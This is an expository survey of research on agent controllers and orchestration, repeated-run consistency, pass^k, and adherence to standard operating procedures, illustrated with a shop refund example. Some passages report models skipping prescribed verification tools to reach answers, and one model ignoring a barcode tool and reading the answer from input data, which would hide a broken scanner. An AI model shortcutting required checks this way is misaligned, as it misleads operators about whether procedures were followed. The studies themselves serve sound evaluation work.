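The pipeline scores each candidate repair by adding the share of previously failing test results that it fixes to the share of previously passing results that it preserves, then chooses the repair with the highest score. A repair that fixes six of eight failures and preserves 18 of 20 passes scores 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65. One that fixes seven failures but preserves ten passes scores 0.875 + 0.50 = 1.375, so the pipeline chooses the first. Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of the problems with one repair and one test per problem, and 60.4% with 40 of each, the best result for a pipeline at the time.

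Finally, they adapted the model to SWE-agent by training it to imitate 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then solved 48.6% of the problems in one attempt, almost the same as the pipeline's result with a single repair. This comes close to supplying the case missing from the Search-R1 comparison, since the model had trained for both kinds of control. However, it had trained extensively for the pipeline and only briefly for the free loop. The loop could also use up to 100 turns per problem.

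Yang and colleagues mainly claim that training a model on a fixed pipeline prepares it to choose its own steps. They adapted four versions of the model to SWE-agent, one from before the pipeline training and one from after each of its three stages. The final version needed about 8 million tokens of recorded runs to match what the original model achieved with about 400 million. It also kept solving more problems after 70 turns, while the original model gained little after 50.

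The pipeline itself may contribute less than this suggests. The version trained only on the 150 billion tokens was about as good as the fully trained one after 200 recorded runs, so training on those tokens accounts for much of the benefit. About 80 billion of them came from synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents interacting with tools, which were shown to the model four times. The model had therefore already been trained on something like free control. A comparison with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary code would help separate these effects.

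Yang and colleagues also counted how many problems each version solved with its first repair and how many more it solved by testing and revising. Over three runs on the 500 problems, the original model solved 484 with its first repair and 94 more by the end. The fully trained model solved 605 and 113 more. Of its 140 additional successes, 121 came from the first repair. Pipeline training thus seems to have improved the work within each step much more than the decisions about what to do next.

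A later test by Yang and colleagues at Nvidia fits this reading. They put Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, through a stage of reinforcement learning on pipeline-style repairs, using another model instead of tests to judge the results. Its average success rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a pipeline and from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands, a free loop similar to SWE-agent. They conclude that better code repair carries over to other harnesses. The one-point gain in OpenHands is small enough to be due to chance, even though they averaged four runs. The finished model, whose training also included reinforcement learning inside OpenHands, scored 50.2% there.

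## Experiments with separate controllers that direct other models

AgentFlow trains only the planner and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Developers can go further and train a separate controller that directs other models, called workers, which do the task. The workers can then include commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

### What the controller learns to decide

The controller runs the same kind of loop as any other agent, but each of its actions is to choose a worker or tool, based on the task and the workers' output so far. In the shop, a controller might send a rambling email to a cheap model to extract the order number, then use a stronger model to determine whether the policy covers the damage. The training program treats the workers as part of the environment, like the order database.

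Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, built a controller called Puppeteer that learns only which agent to activate next. Each agent combines a model, a style of reasoning such as critique or summary, and optionally a tool. Because the controller writes no instructions, its policy only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, one of which ends the run.

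Puppeteer's reward starts with the quality of the final answer, which is 1 or 0 for questions with a known answer. Each step *t* then subtracts a penalty of λ*F* log(1 + *t*/φ), where *F* reflects the computation used, φ is the maximum number of steps and λ sets the penalty's weight. If *F* is 1 and the limit is four steps, then with the λ of 0.1 and slight discount for delay that Dang and colleagues used, a correct answer earns about 0.93 if it takes two steps and 0.79 if it takes four. Token use fell during training in almost every setting. The controller learned to stop earlier when it directed large workers, while with small ones it ran for about as long but chose agents that used less computation.

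*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives its controller more to decide. For up to 50 turns, the controller both chooses a tool and writes the request. It is an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, and its tools include web search, a code interpreter, customer-service functions and other language models, some of them much stronger than itself.

The reward combines correctness, cost, time and the user's preferences among tools:

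*R* = *P* · *M* if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

*M* is a list of measurements of the run: how often it called each tool, whether it was correct, how little it cost and how little time it took. The training program rescales each measurement to between 0 and 1 within a batch of runs. *P* lists the weight the user gives each measurement. Suppose the weights are 1 for correctness, 0.5 for cost and 0 for everything else, and that two correct runs cost 10 and 30 cents while a wrong one costs 5 cents. The correct runs get rewards of 1.4 and 1.0, and the cheapest run gets 0 because it was wrong.

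The differences in cost also let GRPO learn from a group of runs that all succeed. As a side effect, though, the preference terms increase a correct run's reward for each extra call to a favoured tool, even if one call was enough. Only the cost and time terms discourage this.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write a complete workflow before any worker starts. It outputs three lists that specify, for each of up to five steps, which worker to use, what instruction to give it and whether it can read the earlier results. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it in Python. A workflow receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct, 0.5 if the answer is wrong, and 0 if the program can't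 read the workflow.

Code then executes the plan as written, so the Conductor designs workflows rather than choosing steps as results arrive. Its workers answer questions and write code but do not call tools. An extension lets the Conductor read the result and write a second plan, which raised its average on three benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0%. The largest gain was on the programming tasks of BigCodeBench, about three more problems solved out of 148.

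### Comparisons with fixed workflows

Dang and colleagues compared Puppeteer with other systems whose agents all ran on Llama-3.1-8B. These included AFlow and MacNet, which passes work through a fixed network of agents. The four benchmarks cover arithmetic with large numbers, exam questions, software development and writing sentences that connect unrelated concepts.

| System | GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | MMLU-Pro (exams) | SRDD (software) | CommonGen-Hard (writing) | Average |
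|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNet | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 74.3 | 28.6 |
| AFlow | 29.0 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Puppeteer before training | 24.7 | 45.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 50.7 |
| Puppeteer after training | 48.0 | 52.0 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 61.5 |

Puppeteer scored below AFlow before training and about eight points above it afterwards, the same reversal as in the FlowSteer and Search-R1 experiments. About 60% of the final lead comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where a much simpler fixed loop, in which one agent repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 47.5. Using that loop for arithmetic and AFlow for everything else would have given an average of 58.3, much closer to the trained controller's. The controller was also far larger than the workers it directed, since it started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1.

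Training helped less when Puppeteer could choose among several small models. Its average rose only from 62.7 to 63.2, and its scores on arithmetic and software fell. With several large models, its average rose from 68.9 to 77.3. AFlow scored 69.0 using only Llama-3.1-405B, but this comparison is less informative because the two systems had different workers.

The Conductor's headline results compare it only with single models. It averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, while GPT-5, the best single model, averaged 74.8%. Nielsen and colleagues separately report a comparison with fixed schemes, in which the workers gave short outputs and used minimal reasoning. The Conductor averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks, while the best fixed scheme, Mixture-of-Agents, averaged 62.1%. In Mixture-of-Agents, all seven workers answer the question and one of them combines the answers.

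Mixture-of-Agents was a weak baseline here because the program chose the combining model at random. The workers' scores on the coding benchmark ranged from 7% to 58%, so a model that was poor at coding often wrote the final answer. Judging by the models' individual scores, a fixed rule that sent coding problems to GPT-5 and everything else to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have averaged 68.5%, which is better than Mixture-of-Agents and about four points behind the Conductor. That rule benefits from hindsight, but it needs only one model call per question, whereas the Conductor's workflows average three.

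Another test also suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing the right model for each problem. On three benchmarks outside the training data, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%. The Conductor averaged 69.8% when GPT-5 had to perform every step and 72.9% when it could use all the worker models. Dividing up the work added about one point, and mixing models added about three more.

ToolOrchestra's best-known result also compares its trained controller with a single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the controller scored 37.1% and GPT-5 with search and code tools scored 35.1%. Averaged over this exam and FRAMES, a set of factual questions that need several sources, the controller cost 9.2 cents per question and GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents. On τ²-bench, the controller scored 80.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.7%. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on that benchmark, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce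 that result.

The main comparison includes no fixed workflow, such as a rule that tries a cheap model first and calls GPT-5 only if a check fails. The results therefore show that mixing cheap and expensive models saves money, but not that the mixing has to be learned.

*Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) compares a learned controller more directly with hand-designed systems. For each question, the controller, a small network called ARC, picks one of nine workflow patterns, a set of tools, limits on output length and pieces of prompt text. The main reported gain, 31.3 points on three reasoning benchmarks, is over the same model with tools but no multi-step workflow. ARC scored 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for AutoGen's hand-written coordination, a gain of 4.6 points.

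The two systems tied on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, but AutoGen scored higher on medical questions, with 70.5% against 64.6%. GEPA, which automatically improves a prompt's wording, scored 87.1% on the medical questions. Taparia and colleagues attribute its lead to a prompt with about 1,100 tokens of medical advice. For these questions, the prompt's content apparently mattered more than how the steps were arranged.

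### Trained controllers and prompted ones

A prompted model can also act as the controller, so researchers can measure what training adds. Su and colleagues gave several prompted models the same tools and workers as their trained controller. The costs are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Controller | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
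| GPT-5, prompted | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut its cost by two thirds. This is good evidence for training, since the model and the tools stayed the same. The prompted models delegated poorly. GPT-5 passed most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which is why it scored 14 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam as a controller than when it used search and code itself. Without training, Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 too often. Using scores and prices in training can correct both problems, although a designer who noticed them could also add a rule to the prompt.

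The advantage of training was smaller for the Conductor. When Nielsen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the workflows, using the three strongest workers, it averaged 71.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 75.6% for the trained Conductor. Most of the difference came from LiveCodeBench, where the Conductor scored 83.9% and Gemini 70.3%. The Conductor had trained on an earlier version of that benchmark. On the other three, which were absent from its training, it averaged 72.9% and Gemini 72.0%. The Conductor is still useful if it only roughly matches Gemini at this job, because it has 7 billion parameters and is much cheaper to run.

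### Control that costs more than it adds

*LoopArena* tests controllers on 80 long programming tasks, with three runs of each. The worker is always Qwen3.7-Plus, which can edit and run code. After each round of work, a temporary copy of the worker model summarises the worker's progress. The controller reads the summary and tells the worker to continue with a particular assignment, to verify something or to stop. It has no access to the code. None of the controllers had been trained for this role.

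Two baselines help interpret the results. In one, the worker runs to the end without guidance. In the other, a rule restates the original goal whenever the worker pauses, whatever has happened so far.

| Control | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.50% | $2.61 | $9 |
| Rule that restates the goal | 31.25% | $9.47 | $30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.17% | $11.97 | $50 |
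| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.33% | $32.66 | $115 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.75% | $11.58 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.75% | $20.63 | $61 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.17% | $12.69 | $37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.25% | $34.68 | $96 |

Four of the six model controllers beat the rule, but by at most five percentage points. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 87 of 240 runs and the rule in 75, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors if the runs are independent. GLM 5.2 did worse than no control. Much of the better controllers' benefit may therefore come from making the worker continue, which the rule does without reading anything.

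The extra cost comes mainly from the worker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost 15 cents per run as a controller, but its instructions led to long runs, and the worker accounted for about 94% of the total. The estimates assume that providers charge the full price each time a model rereads earlier text. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the costs, probably most for the longest runs. At the estimated full prices, three unguided runs cost less than one run under any form of control. *LoopArena* does not test whether making three unguided runs and choosing the best would also succeed more often than one controlled run.

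Controllers that made better individual decisions did not always do better on full tasks. In a separate test, each controller chose among four instructions at a single point in a run. The correct choice was the instruction that had led to the best result when all four were replayed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came last on this test, with 43.1% correct, but tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on full tasks. GLM 5.2 chose correctly 54.4% of the time but came last on full tasks.

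Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, examined this gap between judgement and results more closely. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used a command line to attempt 21 tasks three times each. A program invoked the controller only after repeated failures, after a lack of progress, every ten steps, and when the agent asked to finish. The controller could let the agent carry on, end the run, or send a standard message advising it to investigate, recover or verify.

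Vats compared five conditions. One had no controller, one used hand-written rules, and one used a small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Another used Jev 1.13, a cheap model built to choose among fixed options. The last was a placebo that chose at random, with the same frequencies as Jev in earlier runs. The relative costs below are averages of the per-task ratios, so they differ from the ratios of the dollar amounts.

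| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Relative cost | Requests to verify per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | 1.00 | None |
| Random placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | $0.206 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.47 | 1.30 |

Jev raised the cost by 19%, with no clear change in the pass rate. Its own fees were about 0.1% of spending, so the increase came from the extra work it caused. The evidence for a cost increase is fairly strong, with a 95% interval from 2% to 36%. The effect on the pass rate is much less certain, and the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point drop to a 13-point rise.

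Jev's ratings were informative. Vats replayed 53 requests to finish from runs without a controller. Jev rated 24 of them as probably complete, and 23 of those had passed. It rated the other 29 as doubtful, but 23 of those had also passed. Acting on the doubtful ratings would mean checking 23 correct solutions to catch six failures. A stricter threshold would avoid many of these checks, but the agent was right so often that even the solutions rated most doubtful were usually correct.

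Ending a run early was the one action designed to save money, but no controller used it in any of the 315 attempts, even though most failures without a controller ended at a time or spending limit. On one task, all 15 attempts reached such a limit.

Vats concludes from the placebo that Jev's choices, not intervention itself, caused the extra cost. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the placebo also requested fewer checks than Jev did. A placebo with the same number of checks would separate the effect of bad timing from that of excessive checking. The tasks were also easy for this agent, which had solved 14 of the 21 in both trial runs. A weaker agent that often stops too soon might benefit more, just as weaker models in the nanophotonics experiment needed the fixed workflow most.

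These results are compatible with the gains from ToolOrchestra's training. The controllers in these two experiments were not trained for the loop they directed, and they advised a single worker instead of choosing among workers with different strengths and prices. A controller that can replace a weak or expensive worker has more ways to improve results or cut costs than one that can only tell the same worker to check again.

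### Rules for clear cases, learning for the rest

Some control decisions are obvious enough to hard-code. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid controller for planning problems, such as rearranging a stack of blocks, that users describe in ordinary language. A language model translates the description into PDDL, a formal language for objects, actions and goals. A conventional planner then searches for a plan, and a validator checks whether it reaches the goal. If the process fails, the controller picks one of 21 agents to repair the PDDL specification or the plan, and the planner tries again.

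Three hard-coded rules cover the obvious cases: the start of a run with no usable specification, a syntax error, and a valid plan. A small trained model handles everything else, such as deciding whether a failure comes from a missing fact, a wrongly defined object type, or two actions in the wrong order. It outputs a single token that identifies the next agent.

Mangannavar and colleagues used imitation for training. They had GPT-5-mini direct repairs on problems from 11 planning domains and kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded about 200 accepted runs to about 5,000 by rewording descriptions and renaming objects.

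They regard every choice in an accepted run as demonstrably correct, but a run can succeed despite a useless repair in the middle. The validator also checks the plan only against the formal specification, so a plan can pass even if it ignores a user requirement that the translation left out. A language model screened the training runs as well, which may have removed some of these cases.

The hybrid matched or exceeded the success rate of GPT-5-mini as a prompted controller and came within three points of Gemini-3-Flash. Control cost $0.004 per task, down from $0.18 with GPT-5-mini, and the whole system made 40% to 50% fewer calls to language models. These results show that a small trained model can replace a large prompted one in this setting. The experiment would need a comparison with a longer list of rules to show that the remaining decisions require learning.

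### Changes in wording, tools and workers

A trained controller may rely on features of its training tasks that later change. *Learning Compositional Meta-Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a router that selects up to three operations for each request, such as retrieving a document, running a calculation or verifying a result. The router is a small text classifier that uses the words and word fragments in the request. The experiment used no live language model, and simple programs simulated the operations.

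The static rules applied one fixed set of operations to each of three kinds of work: data analysis, research and document processing. Both systems handled 108 standard test tasks and 108 tasks with more distant paraphrases.

| Control | Standard tasks | Reworded tasks | Average cost, standard | Average cost, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 100% | 75.9% | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| Static rules | 93.5% | 93.5% | 3.08 | 3.08 |

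On the standard tasks, the learned router performed better than the static rules, and its cost was 43% lower in the benchmark's units. The static rules failed on seven research questions for which the retrieval component was down. The router had learned to delegate these to a specialist.

Rewording the requests reversed the result. The router failed on 26 tasks because it left out a necessary operation. On questions with conflicting sources, for example, it still retrieved the documents but no longer verified which was newer, so it returned outdated information. In one such case, it assigned verification a probability of 0.9%. The rules were unaffected because they run the same operations regardless of wording.

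Each system had a weakness that its designers could probably reduce. The static rules needed one more branch to delegate the question if retrieval failed. With that branch, they would have solved all seven tasks, although someone would have had to foresee the outage. The rules also exceeded the cost limit on a third of the standard tasks, which the success rate does not reflect. The router needed more varied training text. Vidra and colleagues found that cutting the training tasks from 216 to 36 made no difference, because each type of task repeated one template with different values.

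A language model would probably handle paraphrases better than this classifier, so the 24-point drop is a poor estimate for systems such as ToolOrchestra. But the same risk applies to other controllers. If a shop tests its refund controller only on requests that resemble the training data, the controller could score perfectly and still fail when customers phrase things differently.

Su and colleagues tested whether a trained controller could direct language models it had never used. During training, they varied the available tools and their prices so that the controller couldn't memorise one set. For the test, they replaced the language models but kept the search tools and code interpreter. The trained controller scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-bench, compared with 17.8%, 63.5% and 44.8% for the best prompted controller on each.

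The controller kept its lead with the new set of workers but performed worse than it had with the original set. It had scored 80.2% on τ²-bench with the original workers, and its cost per question on the other two benchmarks rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents with the new ones. The new set lacked GPT-5, which explains at least part of the drop. Training another controller on the new set and comparing the two could have separated the effect of weaker workers from that of weaker control.

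The Conductor needed further training to handle a similar change. In this training, Nielsen and colleagues gave it a random subset of workers for each question. Afterward, it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% when only open models were available, and it did as well as before when only commercial models were. The test shows that a controller can learn to cope with a changing set of workers, but not how an unchanged controller would handle a worker absent from all its training.

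ARC's results depend strongly on how similar the old and new tasks are. Taparia and colleagues moved the trained controller to new question sets without further training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy after the move | Accuracy when trained on the new set | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 63.0% | 63.9% | 58.0% |
| DROP | GSM8K | 76.0% | 88.6% | 74.8% |
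| GSM8K | MedQA (medicine) | 57.0% | 64.6% | 70.5% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 19.0% | 34.1% | 34.1% |

The controller's accuracy barely changed in the first move. In the last, it fell by nearly half, and the controller scored well below AutoGen's hand-written coordination. These tests used subsets of the new question sets, so small differences mean little. GAIA also requires tools for images and other media, so a controller trained on it had learned to choose among tools that are of little use for HotpotQA.

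Taparia and colleagues also trained ARC with a 7-billion-parameter worker, then replaced the worker with 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions. Accuracy rose with the size of the worker on all four benchmarks. The learned configurations therefore still work with a stronger model, but a larger model usually improves a fixed workflow too. A more useful test would compare ARC's lead over a fixed workflow before and after the change.

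A new harness could also reduce a trained controller's advantage, even with the same tools and workers, since the harness mattered more than training in the chemistry experiment with CheMatAgent.

Describing workers in a controller's input can make it less dependent on particular ones. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives its controller a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. The controller sets an intermediate goal, plans the steps towards it, assigns them to workers and reads the results before setting the next goal. It scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest alternatives on seven benchmarks, and the learned policy also transferred to sets of workers not used in training.

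Such a controller depends on accurate descriptions of its workers. For ToolOrchestra, another language model wrote each description after reading the worker's attempts at ten sample tasks. If the shop replaced a worker, it could generate a new description this way, but the ten tasks might not include an order with two payments. The description could then list refunds as a strength without any evidence that the new worker can correctly split a refund between two payments.

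## Repeated-run studies of predictability and adherence to procedure

Two refund systems can have the same average success rate and still differ greatly in how predictable they are. Before relying on either one, the shop might want any of four assurances:

- The same request always gets the same answer.
- The system always takes the same path, with the same tool calls in the same order.
- The system takes the path that the SOP prescribes.
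- Every action comes from a limited set that someone has approved beforehand.

The hand-written state machine provides all four, except in steps that use a model. If a model judges whether "arrived in pieces" counts as damage, two identical requests can take different branches. The state machine can also be predictably wrong, as with the $25 return from the order with two payments.

A model that chooses its own steps may provide some of these assurances without the others. It could refund the right amount to the gift card on every run, but check the policy before paying on some runs and after paying on others. The result would be the same, but the order of steps would vary and sometimes violate the SOP.

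### Succeeding every time

The 2024 paper on *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Programming benchmarks already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. pass@k suits tasks where tests can pick out a successful attempt, but an agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt.

If the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, pass^k is the average of *pᵢᵏ* over all tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of solving every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or about 58%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the shop can find out which requests it sometimes fails and send those to an employee.

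The true probabilities are unknown, so testers estimate them from *n* runs of each task. If *c* of the runs succeed, the estimated probability that *k* runs would all succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 2, this gives 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate instead gives 64%, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

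GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight trials, was only about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a sizeable group of tasks almost every time. More recent models score higher but are still consistent on some tasks and not on others. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step tool use in software products, Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8% over three runs. It solved 58.8% of tasks all three times, 28.8% once or twice, and 12.4% never.

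A high pass^k doesn't show that an agent follows the procedure. In the τ-bench paper, removing the written policy from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its success rate on retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there apparently came from common sense. On airline tasks, whose rules are harder to guess, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so two runs with the same input should produce the same output. In practice they often don't, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. On a machine that kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would be 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would be 101. Real processors keep more digits but still make rounding errors that depend on order.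 The order of additions inside a model can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if two candidate tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. If this happened at one token in 10,000, two runs of 500 tokens would differ about 5% of the time, and two runs of 20,000 tokens about 86% of the time. Agents write long texts, so their runs are especially likely to differ.

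In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses, at temperature zero and at each model's recommended temperature. They ran each combination ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of each combination's ten overall scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and temperature zero did not reduce the spread.

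Setting the temperature to zero did delay the point at which runs diverged. For the model DeepSWE in the simpler harness, the first difference typically came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both very early in a run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, another model, Qwen3-32B, produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

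Setting the temperature to zero can also lower the success rate. DeepSWE's fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, while the rate of a third model, Devstral-2, barely changed. A team that sets the temperature to zero for predictability could therefore lose many successful runs without making its runs identical.

Variation between runs also makes small differences between agents hard to detect. With the typical spread in this experiment, detecting a true difference of two points requires about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point requires 36.

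Rounding is probably a minor source of variation in a working shop, where customers phrase the same request differently and tools return different data from day to day. τ-bench includes some of this variation because its simulated customers ran at temperature 1, while the agents ran at zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with reworded instructions and artificial tool failures. Most models coped well with the failures, but several were sensitive to the rewording.

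### Which differences between runs matter

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at the tool calls themselves. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1. The similarity of two runs was

1 − (edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other) / (length of the longer list)

If one refund run looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund, and another skips the policy check, their lists of calls differ by one edit. The longer list has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

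The sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 across runs. The arguments passed to the tools varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. Tasks on which a model kept to nearly the same sequence of tools had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the others. Consistency of arguments was not clearly related to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

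That conclusion wouldn't be safe for refunds, because sending $25 to the gift card takes the same tools in the same order as sending it to the credit card, and only an argument differs. In the τ-bench tests, GPT-4o usually picked the right type of tool, and wrong arguments or wrong information caused 55% of its failures. Many of the arguments in Yagubyan's tasks were search terms and message texts, which can vary without affecting the result. The scoring also required each run to use the necessary tools, so some relationship between tool choice and success was built in.

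Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and suggested monitoring only those steps. But even the hard tasks averaged three tool calls, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. In longer tasks, monitoring only two steps might miss much more.

Rabanser and colleagues found that on longer tasks, agents chose similar kinds of actions on each run but varied their order. Order can be critical in a refund, because a policy check made after the payment can't prevent an improper refund. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. An agent that fails the same task every time gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes, so this score has to be read alongside the success rate.

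*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes deciding beforehand which properties of a result the rest of the process depends on. Two results are equivalent if they agree on those properties. For the shop's refunds, the properties might include the amount returned to each payment method and whether the check came before the payment, but not the wording of the reply. Runs can then vary freely as long as a fixed check at the end accepts the result. The paper doesn't test this design in an experiment. The design works best for software changes, which a team can inspect before adopting. If the shop can't reverse a refund, it needs to run the check before making the payment.

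### The whole procedure or one step at a time

How an agent receives a procedure may affect whether it follows the prescribed path. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four models in 13 business domains, such as classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. They presented the same standard operating procedure (SOP) content in two ways. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole SOP and the model worked through it alone. In the other, a server released one step at a time, waiting for the model to report a result before releasing the next.

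A run counted as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools the task required. The table lists the value for the whole SOP first, then the value for single steps. It covers 12 domains and leaves out one that had too many branches for this measure.

| Model | Adherent runs | Distinct tool sequences per domain | Share on the most common sequence | Correct and adherent | Change in all correct answers |
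|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 20.0 → 29.3 | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 8.9 → 4.8 | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 10.7 → 5.1 | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 6.6 → 5.6 | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model. The small model, Ministral, benefited most, because it often lost track of its place in the full document. Its rate of correct, adherent runs rose by 6.5 points, but about two thirds of that gain came from answers that had already been correct but were reached without following the procedure. The three more capable models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

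Each model attempted each task only once, so the sequences in the tool-sequence columns come from different cases in the same domain, not from repeats of one case. Some of the variety is legitimate, since different customers need different branches. The counts also include only adherent runs. Ministral had many more of those when it received single steps, which may explain part of the rise from 20.0 to 29.3.

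In a domain where the agent verifies a business's identity, models given the whole SOP in the prompt often reached the correct answer without following the procedure. Between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used fewer than half of the prescribed verification tools. Schabert and Peters describe these runs as using none. Kimi K2.5, the most capable model, had 34 such runs among its 71 correct ones. Giving the models one step at a time reduced the share to 8% for Ministral and to zero for the others.

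Most of these shortcuts did not turn into properly checked correct answers. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of the 90 cases correctly with the whole SOP, 36 of them without the checks. With single steps, it answered only 35 correctly. The right answer may often have been easy to guess from the application, or the checks may sometimes have led the model to a wrong answer.

Schabert and Peters found a clear case of misleading checks in a warehouse domain that they excluded from the main results. A simulated barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 57% with the whole SOP because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from the input data. It scored 45% when it followed the steps. The shortcut raised the score, but in a real warehouse it would also have hidden a broken scanner.

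The size of the improvement in adherence depends on how many of the expected tools a run must call. If it must call all of them instead of half, single steps lower adherence for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Neither threshold is clearly right, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task requires. Schabert and Peters derived the list from successful runs, once with the whole SOP and once with single steps, and each time the other method looked worse.

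Both thresholds also leave out the order of the calls, their arguments, and whether the model used the results. A run would count as fully adherent even if the model paid first and checked the policy afterwards. AGENTORCH, by contrast, compared each run's calls with a recorded sequence.

Running an SOP one step at a time had drawbacks where later steps affect earlier decisions. The share of runs that were both correct and adherent fell by 21.6 points in video classification, which has many branches, but rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where the models had often abandoned the SOP. Costs rose to 2.1–2.9 times the original, mainly because the models reread the growing conversation at every step. Schabert and Peters had used records of single-step runs to correct errors in some SOPs before the main experiment, which may have favoured the single-step condition.

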